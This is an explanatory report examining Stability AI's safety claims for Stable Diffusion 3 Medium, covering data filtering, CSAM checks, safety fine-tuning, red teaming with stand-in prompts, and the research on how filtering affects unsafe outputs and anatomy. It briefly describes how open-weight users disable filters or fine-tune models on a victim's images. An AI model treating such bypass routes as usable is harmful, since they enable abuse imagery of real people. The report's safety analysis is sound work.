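# Stability AI's safety claims for Stable Diffusion 3 and SD3 Medium

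## The two releases and what Stability AI said about safety

Stable Diffusion 3 is a family of text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, or prompts. Stability AI, a company based in London, announced the family on 22 February 2024. On 12 June it released the weights of one member, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3 Medium), for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Stability AI said it had filtered the training data, tested the model and built in safeguards against misuse, but it gave few details. Users soon complained that SD3 Medium drew distorted human bodies, and many blamed the filtering.

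### How the models learn, and why open weights are hard to control

A text-to-image model begins as a neural network full of random numbers, its parameters. Developers train it on captioned images that they have spoiled with noise. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, give the recipe for Stable Diffusion 3. They mix an image x with random noise ε in a proportion t:

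z = (1 − t)x + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives z, t and the caption, and predicts ε − x, the direction from the image to the noise. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the squared error. To generate a new picture, the trained model takes the user's prompt in place of the caption, starts from pure noise and moves in small steps opposite to the predicted direction. The researchers' tests used up to 50 steps.

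The network learns what a hand or a face is from images and captions, so the choice of images matters. In the model card (the technical description that comes with the download), *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, Stability AI reports that it pre-trained the model, the first and largest stage of training, on 1 billion images. It then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on 30 million images chosen for their looks, content and style, and 3 million images of preference data. If a developer leaves out a kind of picture, the model should get worse at drawing it, but may still produce it by combining things it learned separately. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that, until late 2023, researchers thought image generators produced child sexual abuse material (CSAM) only by combining what they had learned from adult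 pornography and harmless photographs of children.

A company that keeps a model on its own servers has more ways to control its use. On its hosted service, Stability AI checks both the prompt and the finished image, and its filter blurs the image or blocks its generation. The company can tighten such a filter overnight. With open weights, the model runs on the user's own machine, where the company can't see prompts or images and the user can switch off any included filter. Users can also fine-tune the model to restore what the developer left out. In *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection described to 404 Media the worst case, in which an offender downloads Stable Diffusion, trains a small add-on with pictures of one victim, and generates new images of that victim.

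Easy fine-tuning is also a selling point. In its June announcement, *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, Stability AI praised the model for "absorbing nuanced details from small datasets". This ability lets illustrators teach the model their personal style, but it also lets other users teach it pornography. Once someone has downloaded the model, the company can control its use mainly through legal means: a license and an Acceptable Use Policy that lists forbidden uses.

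### The first Stable Diffusion and LAION-5B

Stability AI and its partners had released the first Stable Diffusion to researchers in August 2022. They released it to everyone later that month, on 22 August according to Willison (2022), *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. It ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The company included a safety classifier, a program that removes unwanted pictures from the output, and switched it on by default. But Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that users could "readily" adjust the classifier's settings.

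The training images came from LAION-Aesthetics, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. A program selected them from LAION-5B by scoring how "beautiful" each picture was. LAION-5B lists more than five billion links to images on the open web, with their captions. The German nonprofit LAION compiled it from an existing crawl of the internet, and Stability AI helped pay for it.

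In December 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the collection contained CSAM (Thiel, 2023). US law bars most researchers from viewing such material, so he worked largely without looking at the images. He took the links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe and ran them through PhotoDNA, a tool that reduces an image to a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to view the images, confirmed matches. Thiel then searched the collection for images similar to the confirmed ones. 404 Media reported that he found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts had validated 1,008. Thiel considered this a serious undercount, partly because many links had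 died and the lists of known images are incomplete.

LAION immediately withdrew its datasets. It put LAION-5B back online the next year with thousands of links removed, as 404 Media reported in *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024).

The count covers the whole collection, so it does not show how many of these images were used to train any particular model. Stability AI replied that it had trained its models on a "filtered subset" and had fine-tuned them afterwards to reduce what remained. Thiel thought that a few thousand images among billions probably had some influence on what the models could draw, though he did not claim that the change was drastic. He also thought that repeated copies of the same image could reinforce the likeness of a real victim.

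The Stanford report identified an older version, Stable Diffusion 1.5, as the most popular model for making explicit images. Stability AI pointed out that another company, Runway, had released it, but by then it made little difference who had done so. "We can't take that back," Richardson told O'Brien and Hadero, because the open-weights model was already on many people's own machines.

### From the preview to the weights

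Stability AI therefore had good reason to talk about safety when it announced Stable Diffusion 3 two months later, on 22 February 2024. The announcement, *Stable Diffusion 3*, opened a waiting list for an early preview of the models, which then ranged from 800 million to 8 billion parameters. Larger models can generally produce better images but need more powerful computers. The company said it would use the preview to improve performance and safety "ahead of an open release".

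The research paper by Esser and colleagues followed in March. Later that month Emad Mostaque, the founder, resigned as chief executive and left the board, and Stability AI put its chief operating officer and chief technology officer jointly in charge for the interim. In *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, Metz and Bergen (2024) described a company in turmoil, with staff leaving. Some of the people who had promised a safe open release in February had therefore left by the time of the release in June.

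On 23 April Stability AI joined Google, Meta, OpenAI and others in child-safety commitments organised by Thorn (2024), a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, and the group All Tech Is Human. The company was more definite here than in its product announcements. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits it to assess its own models for their potential to generate child sexual abuse material before hosting them, for instance by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output.

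The release of 12 June covered one size only, the 2-billion-parameter SD3 Medium. The 8-billion-parameter version stayed on the company's servers.

### The wording of the safety statements

In February, Stability AI devoted a single paragraph to safety. It said it had taken and would continue to take "reasonable steps to prevent the misuse" of the model by bad actors, and that it had "introduced numerous safeguards" for the preview, but it did not name any of them. Techzine remarked that the company had not disclosed the specific measures, and PetaPixel's *Stability AI Preview Next-Gen AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion 3* (2024) pointed out that it had said almost nothing about the training data.

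The June announcement repeats the February paragraph almost word for word. The main addition is a claim that Stability AI had carried out "extensive internal and external testing of this model". The company still calls the safeguards "numerous" without naming any, but now adds that they are meant "to prevent harms". The wording does not reflect the change in how the model was released. In February the weights had not left the company, so the safeguards could have included checks on its own servers. Those checks would not apply to copies of the weights that people downloaded in June and ran themselves.

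The June post now online is marked "Edited on July 5th". The edit evidently updated the license to the new one from that month, since one sentence still names the old one. The claim about testing predates the edit, since 404 Media had already quoted it in *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* (2024).

Stability AI gave more detail in the model's FAQ, also titled *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*. It wrote that it had trained SD3 Medium on filtered data, which "makes it harder for the model to generate harmful content downstream", and had added "embedded safeguards" that help prevent harmful images. It also wrote that it had trained the model "to resist attempts to create unsafe content" that breaks the Acceptable Use Policy. This is the company's boldest safety claim, because it suggests that the model can recognise a bad request and refuse it. Chatbots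 often get such training, but Esser and colleagues describe none for Stable Diffusion 3. Their final training stage used people's preferences between pictures, and the gains they report from it are better-looking images, better spelling and images that match the prompt more closely. Perhaps the company did safety training that it never described, or perhaps "trained to resist" overstates what was only data filtering.

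The model card was more cautious than the announcement. Stability AI described its measures as "intended to reduce the risk of severe harms" and its safeguards as an attempt to balance usefulness against preventing harm. It warned that filtering "does not guarantee that all possible harmful content has been removed". The announcement called the testing "extensive", but according to the model card it was done "primarily in English and may not cover all possible harms". The company advised developers to run their own tests and add protections suited to their products. This left them with a good part of the safety work, which was not clear from the announcement alone.

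The research paper's safety claims are narrower but no more modest. Esser and colleagues list the kinds of images they filtered out and call filtering "effective at constraining undesirable capabilities", but they promise nothing about the finished product and report no safety tests. In the customary broader impact statement, they write that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This is odd because Stability AI was advertising its care about misuse of the model, and the Stanford report had come out less than three months earlier.

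### What an outsider could check

Much of this language is too vague to test. "Reasonable steps" sets no standard, and "numerous" safeguards sets no minimum number. "Extensive" testing could mean a week or a year. Even the FAQ's "help prevent" would be true if a safeguard stopped one bad picture in a thousand. No discovery about SD3 Medium could have shown these statements to be false, so even if they are true, they are poor evidence that the model is safe.

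The claim that the model resists unsafe requests is easier to test, since anyone with the weights can run a list of such prompts and count the results. *Stable Safety*, the page to which both the June post and the model card refer readers, also presents this as a benefit of openness, saying that open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood". Stability AI did not supply a figure to compare the count with.

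According to the model card, the download contains the weights in several packagings, three text encoders (networks that turn the prompt into numbers), example workflows and the license. The card lists no separate safety classifier like the one from 2022. Any "embedded safeguards" are therefore most likely in the weights themselves, as an effect of training, and can only be found by experimenting on the model.

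Stability AI's claim that it filtered the training data is specific, but outsiders cannot inspect the evidence for it. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published the list of links. The SD3 Medium model card mentions only "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data" and does not name a dataset. Researchers can try to infer what the training set lacked from the images the model produces, but this is a much weaker check than examining the set.

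The model card lists the harms that the testers looked for: the sexual abuse or exploitation of children, gore and extreme violence, sexually explicit pictures, and nude images of people who had not agreed to them. It does not identify the external testers, or give the number of prompts they tried or how often the model failed. Outsiders with the weights could repeat much of this kind of testing, but they could not safely repeat the part about child abuse, because a successful attack on the model may itself produce illegal images. The public therefore depends most on the company's word for the gravest of these harms.

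## How the training data were filtered and the model tested

Stability AI filters pictures out of the data before training begins, adjusts the model afterwards with extra training, and then has testers look for harmful abilities that remain. On the hosted service, further filters check each request and each finished image. Only the data filtering and the extra training change the weights, so people who download the model get only those two safeguards.

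### The filters on the training data

Esser and colleagues describe three filters in a single paragraph. They removed sexually explicit pictures using NSFW ("not safe for work") classifiers, programs that score how likely a picture is to be explicit. They removed pictures that a rating system scored low for visual appeal. They also removed near-duplicates to keep the model from reproducing its training pictures. None of these filters targets violence or gore, which Stability AI's testers later looked for. As evidence that filtering works, the researchers cite 2022 work by Nichol and give no test of their own.

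A classifier gives each picture a score, say between 0 and 1, and the developer removes every picture above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more explicit pictures but also more harmless ones. In an invented example, a collection of 1 million pictures contains 20,000 explicit ones. A threshold of 0.8 removes 90% of the explicit pictures and 0.5% of the harmless ones, so 2,000 explicit pictures remain and 4,900 harmless ones are lost. A threshold of 0.2 removes 99% of the explicit pictures and 5% of the harmless ones, so only 200 explicit pictures remain but 49,000 harmless ones are lost.

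With a billion pictures, all these figures would be a thousand times larger. Even the strict filter would leave 200,000 explicit pictures and discard 49 million harmless ones. The discarded harmless pictures would probably not be a random sample, because a classifier is most likely to misjudge those that resemble explicit ones, such as pictures of swimmers or nursing mothers.

Esser and colleagues do not name their classifiers or give the thresholds, the error rates or the share of images removed. The model card doesn't give these details either. Its figures, such as the 1 billion images for pre-training, cover only the images that Stability AI used. Outsiders can't work out how many it removed without knowing how many it started with.

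In its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* for April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI says that it filters training data with in-house and open-source NSFW classifiers and that it does not collect data from adult websites or the dark web. Avoiding these sources should leave fewer explicit pictures for the classifiers to catch, though ordinary websites contain some too.

This secrecy was normal for the industry. In November 2026, OpenAI published evaluation details for a classifier that detects child abuse images. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) called this "a rare move". Without such details, an outsider can't tell whether Stability AI's filter was closer to the strict filter or the loose one in the example.

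### Removing near-duplicates

Esser and colleagues explain the removal of duplicates much more fully. They used SSCD, a neural network that turns each picture into a list of numbers and gives copies and near-copies similar lists. Comparing every pair in a collection of a billion pictures would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. They therefore sorted the pictures into 16,000 clusters by similarity and searched for duplicates only within each cluster. This cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 16,000 if the clusters are of equal size, but it misses duplicates that land in different clusters.

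Within a cluster, the program takes one picture at a time and marks every other picture that is similar enough to it. It skips pictures it has already marked, so one copy of each remains. The developer also has to choose a threshold here, and the researchers tried several on 1,000 random clusters before picking four for the final run.

The researchers then tested the method on two small models built like the older Stable Diffusion 2.1. They had removed only exact duplicates from one model's training data, but had also removed near-duplicates from the other's. They took the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures and generated 500 new images from each caption. Each image started from different random noise, so if many came out almost the same, the model had probably memorised a training picture. The researchers counted images as memorised if they belonged to a group of at least ten that all closely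 matched one another. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of memorised images about fivefold.

Thiel had warned that repeated copies of a child abuse image could reinforce the likeness of a real victim. Removing duplicates should reduce that risk, but the experiment measured memorisation in general, and on a different model. Deduplication also keeps one copy of every explicit picture that the classifier missed, so it does little to stop the model from learning what such pictures look like.

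### Looking for child abuse images

A filter for adult content may miss CSAM. Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in Thorn's annual progress report, *Safety by Design*, point out that the people who make CSAM often try to hide where they made it, that the pictures can be of low quality, and that material which exploits children may contain no nudity. For this reason, Thorn's blog post published alongside the report, also titled *Safety by Design* (2025), recommends specialised tools and expert review. The research paper on Stable Diffusion 3 does not mention either.

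Stability AI writes in its transparency report that it compared part of its training data with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images, as Thiel had done with LAION-5B. The lists of fingerprints came from Thorn and from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet. The company found no matches.

This finding is more reassuring the more data Stability AI checked, but the company says only that it checked "a subset of our current training data". By Thiel's count, LAION-5B had less than one suspected abuse image per 1.5 million links. At that rate, a random sample of a million images would have a better than even chance of containing no suspected abuse images, while a sample of 100 million would contain dozens. The "current" data also may not be the data used to train SD3 Medium, because Esser and colleagues had already trained a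 2-billion-parameter version by March 2024, before the period covered by the transparency report.

A model trained without any CSAM may still be able to generate it by combining what it learned from images of children with what it learned from adult sexual images. To address this risk, Stability AI committed in April 2024, alongside Thorn and All Tech Is Human, to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content in the training data for its image, video and audio models. One way is to remove all sexual content, which is what an NSFW filter attempts. Another is to keep the adult sexual content and remove depictions of children, which requires a program that can estimate ages.

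The transparency report does not mention the separation, so the company was probably relying on its general filter. In that case, the separation depended on the filter's error rate, which the company did not publish. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios and signed the same commitments, disclosed more. It told Thorn that its programs for detecting sexual content were about 95% accurate and that its age-estimation tools generally did worse.

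### Safety training

The next safeguard changes the model itself. Stability AI lists fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs" among its techniques. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adjusted table is

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two thin tables with far fewer entries than W. Esser and colleagues used this method with people's preferences between pictures, and their numbers show the saving. In their 2-billion-parameter model, a square table of 1,536 by 1,536 has about 2.4 million entries. The two thin tables, each 1,536 by 128, have about 390,000 together, or a sixth as many. A safety LoRA would work in the same way, but with training examples meant to steer the model away from harmful images. Stability AI doesn't give the size of its safety LoRAs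 or describe the examples.

This lends some support to the FAQ's claim that the company had trained SD3 Medium "to resist" unsafe requests, because it shows that Stability AI had methods for such training. But the transparency report describes these methods as general practice across the company's models, and does not say that the company used any of them on SD3 Medium. It also says they aim to remove "concepts" from a model. A model that has lost a concept will draw something else when a user asks for it, rather than recognise a bad request and refuse. Either kind of training changes the weights, so its effects come with the download, although users can then fine-tune the model themselves.

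### What the red teaming could show

As Meta told Thorn, US federal law forbids anyone to create CSAM, or attempt to, even when testing a safety system. For its red teaming, Stability AI used prompts about adult nudity and adult sexual activity as a stand-in.

The reasoning behind this test is sound but limited. A model that can't draw sexual images of adults has little sexual content to combine with its ability to depict children. If it can draw them, that is a warning sign, but it doesn't establish whether the model would produce CSAM. The most useful result would therefore be how often each model produced sexual images of adults.

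Stability AI instead says that it tested 100% of its generative models in this way and found problems related to CSAM or other child sexual exploitation material in 0%. It does not define "problem", so it is unclear whether a model that readily drew naked adults would have counted as having one. The figures also combine image, video, 3D and audio models, and Stability AI does not say how many there were.

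The company says that when red teaming finds a harmful ability, it fine-tunes the model again before release to remove it. The 0% could therefore mean that the data filters worked and no model ever failed, or that some models failed at first and passed only after the extra fine-tuning.

The number of attempts matters too. If testers try n prompts and none produces a harmful image, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Three hundred clean results would be compatible with a failure rate of 1%, which is high for a model that people use to make thousands of images. This limit applies only to prompts like the ones tested, and someone set on misuse will look for others. Stability AI does not say how many prompts or responses it tested, whereas Google told Thorn that it had developed over 19,000 adversarial prompts for child safety and that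 its 2024 tests covered more than 700,000 model responses.

The best evidence in the transparency report is an exercise with the Online CSEA Covert Intelligence Team, a British law-enforcement unit that deals with child sexual exploitation and abuse. Stability AI writes that it and the team tested "our Stable Diffusion 3 model" before release and that nobody could generate CSAM with it. The exercise involved outside experts and apparently tested directly whether the model could produce CSAM. It also fits the company's April 2024 commitment to work with law enforcement where possible so that it could test its models legally.

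But Stable Diffusion 3 includes several models, and the transparency report does not say which one the police tested. According to the FAQ, Stability AI offered the 8-billion-parameter version, "Large", through its API, the interface that lets other programs use a model on the company's servers. "Before release" could refer to that version or to the SD3 Medium weights. If the police tested a model on the company's servers, the filters there may have blocked some images that the weights alone would have produced. The company does not say how many prompts the testers used in this exercise either, or whether they tried versions that users had fine-tuned. If the model was SD3 Medium, the result makes it less likely that the original model produces CSAM easily, but it can't establish much about altered copies.

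Direct testing may become easier. In Britain, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. It lets the government permit organisations to possess image generators made for child abuse material for purposes such as testing what they can do, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The government planned to authorise technology firms and child-safety charities to test AI systems before release, Greenberg reported in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*. Researchers have also developed a way to test a model for harmful abilities without generating images, which WebWire described in July 2026 in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. Both developments came after the release of SD3 Medium, but testers could still apply these methods to it because Stability AI published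 the weights.

### Safeguards that stay on the server

The hosted service has the most safeguards. A filter checks the text of each prompt. An NSFW classifier checks images and videos that users upload, and can block the generation of new ones. The service also rejects uploaded images that match Thorn's list of known CSAM. Human moderators review flagged material and a sample of the rest, and can warn users or close their accounts. A business that builds on the API can attach an identifier to each of its customers, which helps it trace misuse to a particular person.

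Stability AI reports the child sexual abuse material it detects to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. It sent 13 reports in the year to April 2025, some of which may concern the same user. The number could be low because there were few attempts or because the filters missed some. It covers only activity that passed through the company's own systems.

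These safeguards don't work for downloaded weights. The filters are separate programs that run on Stability AI's machines before and after the model, and the moderators rely on the company's records of what users do. When someone runs SD3 Medium at home, the company has no record of what they do and no account it can close.

Three teenagers in Tennessee were suing Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI over sexual images that someone had made from their photographs. In July 2026 they added Stability AI as a defendant, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). They allege that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability AI's image tools. Stability AI replied that it had "implemented robust safeguards" and that safety was a top priority. According to CyberScoop, the plaintiffs also accuse the company of releasing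 Stable Diffusion 1.0 with open weights although it knew that the training data had included CSAM, and of declining to change its guardrails in response. They further allege that it could have restricted its more recent models but chose not to. These allegations do not show what SD3 Medium in particular can produce.

The downloadable model also comes without the labels that mark an image as AI-generated. Stability AI adds these on its API, using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. After the model has generated an image, the service adds the model's name and version to the file and signs this information with a cryptographic certificate, so that others can check who issued it. The company could not put its secret signing key in a public download, since anyone could then sign any image in its name. A watermark hidden in the image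 itself might avoid this problem, but Stability AI says that the other kinds of watermark it looked at made the images worse.

Stability AI has not met its commitment on provenance. In April 2024 it promised to include provenance information "by default in any image or video that our models output". A year later it acknowledged in the transparency report that it had not done so for its openly released models. Thorn found that the use of provenance labels across open-source releases was "nearly zero".

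### How far anyone has checked

Thorn let companies report their progress by answering a survey or by supplying a link to a report of their own. Companies that answered the survey could also agree to an analysis of what they had promised but not yet done. According to Metaphysic's entry, for example, the company had not yet made red teaming for CSAM a regular part of its work. Stability AI supplied a link to its transparency report. The company has no entry in the parts of Portnoff and Simpson's report on training data, stress-testing and provenance, so Thorn did not list any gaps for it there. Thorn did not audit or independently confirm what any company told it.

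Stability AI promised to include a child safety section in its model cards. Seven weeks later, it released SD3 Medium with a card that has only a general safety section and does not describe the stand-in prompts or the police exercise.

The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation, takes a more favorable view. Its 2026 guidance, *Transparency reporting for generative AI*, lists Stability AI's child safety page as an example of "robust" transparency reporting. Members fund the group, and Stability AI joined in 2025, according to the group's *Annual transparency report 2025*. The guidance also advises companies to explain how they arrive at their figures and what the figures mean in real terms, but Stability AI explains little of either for its 100% and 0% figures.

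When it joined the commitments, Stability AI agreed to publish progress updates every year from 2025. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published one for the period after April 2025.

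## What filtering does to safety and to images of people

SD3 Medium often failed to draw people lying down. Notoriously, a woman lying on grass tended to come out with fused or missing limbs. 404 Media described a Reddit forum filled with images of mangled hands and upside-down bodies. In PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024), a user called quill18 reported getting monsters even from the prompt "photograph of a person napping in a living room" with the provided example workflow. Another user got about one decent image in 20 attempts at the same prompt. Stability AI had advertised more realistic hands and faces. Users agreed that the model was good at lettering.

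People tend to post their worst pictures, so these complaints don't show how often the model fails. But Stability AI later acknowledged the problem, and the argument since then has been about the cause.

### The case against the filter

Many users blamed the removal of sexual images from the training data. Justin Maier, the head of Civitai, a site where people share image models, wrote in *The Evolution of Image Gen with SD3* (2024) that the cause was "safety", meaning Stability AI's safety from liability. He compared the release to Stable Diffusion 2, for which the company had pruned so much data that the model struggled with realistic humans, but wrote only that something similar "may have happened" with SD3 Medium.

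Critics have made two claims about how filtering out nudity harms images of people. One is that models learn anatomy from nudity itself. A model uses the same weights for everything it draws, so a gap in one part of the body might spoil others. Maier had made this argument about SDXL, Stability AI's model of July 2023, when he said that leaving out penises "means that fingers look funny now". The other claim is that the filter also removes harmless pictures of people, leaving the model too few bodies of any kind to learn from.

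SDXL is hard to reconcile with the claim about nudity. According to Maier, Stability AI had also filtered adult content out of SDXL's training data, yet Techzine reported that SDXL Turbo, a faster version, did not have SD3 Medium's problems. A lack of nudity can't explain why the two models differ unless SD3 Medium's filter was much stricter.

Stable Diffusion 2 better supports the claim about harmless pictures. Stability AI released the model in November 2022 after filtering its training data with LAION's NSFW classifier. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". It then fine-tuned the model on data from a less aggressive filter, which still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes. The company reported that the new model, version 2.1, was better at anatomy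 and hands.

Comparing versions 2.0 and 2.1 gives better evidence about filtering than comparing versions 1 and 2, because Stability AI also replaced the text encoder in version 2. The effect of the filter is still hard to separate, since version 2.1 had more training as well as different data. But if loosening the filter helped, it did so by restoring ordinary pictures of people, because the company still removed pornography.

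OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that broad filters for sexual content had removed a disproportionate number of images of women, which made the company's image generator less likely to draw women. OpenAI suggested two reasons: public image collections may contain more sexualised pictures of women, and the classifier may have learned a bias of its own. It relaxed the broad filters and added narrower ones for specific content such as graphic sexualisation.

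This finding concerns how often a model draws women, not how accurately it draws their bodies, but it shows that a filter can mistakenly remove one kind of picture much more often than others. The same could happen with a pose. Suppose a collection of 1 million pictures includes 5,000 of people lying down, and a strict filter discards 49,000 harmless pictures, 2,000 of which show people lying down. The model would lose 40% of its examples of the pose, although the filter would have discarded only about 5% of the harmless pictures overall.

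OpenAI could also relax its filter with less risk than Stability AI could, because it kept DALL·E 3 on its own servers, where it could still check prompts and finished images.

### Stability AI's explanation and the other candidates

Stability AI gave its own explanation in its July 2024 *License Update*. It wrote that its initial testing had shown SD3 Medium to be a much better base model than SDXL "in most cases". It said users had then found "critical quality issues", mainly with "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set".

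This explanation is compatible with the critics'. A pose can be rare in the training data because few people photograph it or because a filter removed the photographs. The company did not say which, and it did not mention the filter. It did attribute the fault to the training data rather than to users' prompts, which narrows the possible causes a little.

If the NSFW filter caused the failures, they should cluster around pictures that a classifier might mistake for explicit ones, such as people on beds or beaches, and retraining with a more accurate filter should fix them. A woman lying on grass fits this prediction fairly well. But Maier's post also featured a bizarre "Superman lying in the grass", and a pornography filter would not typically remove images of Superman. That failure looks more like the result of a general shortage of training images of people lying down, though a filter could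 have contributed to that too.

Fewer people blame the aesthetic filter, which removed pictures with low scores for visual appeal. It may well have discarded many amateur snapshots of people sprawled on sofas and lawns. If so, the model should also have become worse at ordinary scenes without people. In a complaint to PetaPixel's readers, one user said that all their usual prompts gave worse results than before, but this is weak evidence.

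If safety fine-tuning caused the damage instead, the model should have drawn bodies correctly before that training and badly after it, and the damage should be worst for prompts that resemble those the training targeted. Stability AI could check this by comparing its saved copies of the model, if it did such training on SD3 Medium at all.

404 Media reported that some users got better-formed bodies in their images by putting sexual terms in the negative prompt, which lists what the picture should not contain. But *The Prodigal Son Returns, SD3's Civitai Hurdles, SD3 Best Practices* (2024), from the newsletter Diffusion Digest, advised against relying on negative prompts because the model largely ignored them. Some of the improvement may have been luck. If one image in 20 is decent, a user who changes the negative prompt and generates four more images has a 19% chance of getting at least one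 decent image even if the change does nothing (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19).

Size is another possible cause, since SD3 Medium had only a quarter as many parameters as the largest version. If size was the problem, the largest version should draw the same scenes well after training on the same data. A good picture from the hosted service wouldn't show that size was the cause, because Stability AI may have fine-tuned the hosted model differently.

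Users may also have been prompting the model badly. Diffusion Digest recommended full English sentences, images of about one megapixel, and certain samplers, the programs that turn noise into a picture step by step. This advice probably helped. On the forum site Lemmy, a user called j4k3 posted pictures of the grass scene and argued that they would have been impossible if Stability AI had truly filtered it out. The pictures are fair evidence that the model had learned something about the scene. But quill18 had used the supplied workflow and tried highly descriptive prompts, without success. Needing special handling to draw a person taking a nap is also a fault in the model.

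Malformed bodies may also have a cause unrelated to censorship. In *Recurring bigasp flesh monstrosities* (bbbla), a user of a different model, bigASP 3, called it "extremely uncensored" but still complained of confused limbs. Its developer blamed the lack of reinforcement learning or tightly focused fine-tuning after the main training. In the developer's view, a model meant to cover every possible image will sometimes produce pictures it can't render properly, and the later training teaches it to avoid them. This is one forum thread about a 9-billion-parameter model, but it suggests that neither plenty of nudity in the training data nor a larger model guarantees well-formed bodies. The explanation only partly applies to SD3 Medium, because Stability AI did fine-tune it on attractive pictures and on people's preferences.

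Given the precedent of Stable Diffusion 2, an overzealous filter is the most plausible single cause of the malformed bodies, though several causes may have combined. To isolate the filter's effect, someone would have to train SD3 Medium twice with the same recipe, once on filtered and once on unfiltered data, and compare how many malformed bodies each version produces.

### How much safety filtering buys

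Researchers have run an experiment of this kind for safety, though not for anatomy. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator several times, varying the share of unsafe pictures in the training data. Their model has 1.2 billion parameters and uses the same general design as Stable Diffusion 3. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators.

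The researchers started with 7.94 million pictures. LlavaGuard, a classifier that covers nine kinds of content, including nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm, marked 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe. The researchers trained one model on all the pictures and another on only those not marked unsafe. For two more models, they duplicated unsafe pictures until these made up 5% of the data for one and 9.6% for the other.

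Each model then generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts meant to produce unsafe images. The researchers used LlavaGuard to judge the results. The last column of the table gives the overall rate after they fine-tuned each model on a small set of attractive, harmless images.

| Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe outputs, harmless prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | All prompts, after fine-tuning |
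|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Filtering therefore reduces unsafe outputs but does not eliminate them. Removing every picture that LlavaGuard had marked cut unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6%. Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates but also rated the filtered model the safest. When the researchers repeated the training from five random starting points, the averages were 17.7% with the filter and 21.8% without it, so the gap of about four points is reliable, although the exact rates vary from run to run.

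The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of prompts. For the filtered model, the calculation is

0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 18.3 ≈ 16.6

If only one prompt in a hundred were adversarial, the overall rate would be 0.99 × 1.2 + 0.01 × 18.3, or about 1.4%. The unfiltered model would score slightly better, at about 1.1%, but only because of noise in the results for harmless prompts. So the 16.6% figure doesn't estimate what ordinary users would see. The filter matters when someone is trying to get unsafe pictures, and open weights let that person try as many times as they want.

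The effect was clearest for the content that Stability AI says it filtered. LlavaGuard put 4.5% of the unfiltered model's outputs in its nudity category and 2.7% of the filtered model's, a drop of about 40%. This supports the company's modest claim that filtering "makes it harder" to generate harmful content. The researchers found no consistent relationship between the share of unsafe training data and outputs showing hate or self-harm.

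With the amount of training fixed, the share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a smaller collection of 1 million, unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A few hundred thousand explicit pictures left among SD3 Medium's billion would be a tiny fraction, so they might do little harm.

Friedrich and colleagues also fitted a curve to their results. If p is the percentage of unsafe training pictures and q the percentage of unsafe outputs, then

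q = 16.6 + 10.6 × pⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + pⁿ), with n = 1.16

The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens. For the earlier invented example of a loose and a strict filter, it gives rough estimates of 23.4% unsafe outputs without a filter, 17.8% with the loose filter and 16.7% with the strict one. The strict filter would therefore reduce unsafe outputs by only about one percentage point more than the loose one, while discarding ten times as many harmless pictures. The trade-off for SD3 Medium could be quite different, since the curve comes from another model and covers many kinds of harm.

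### Why a filtered model still makes unsafe pictures

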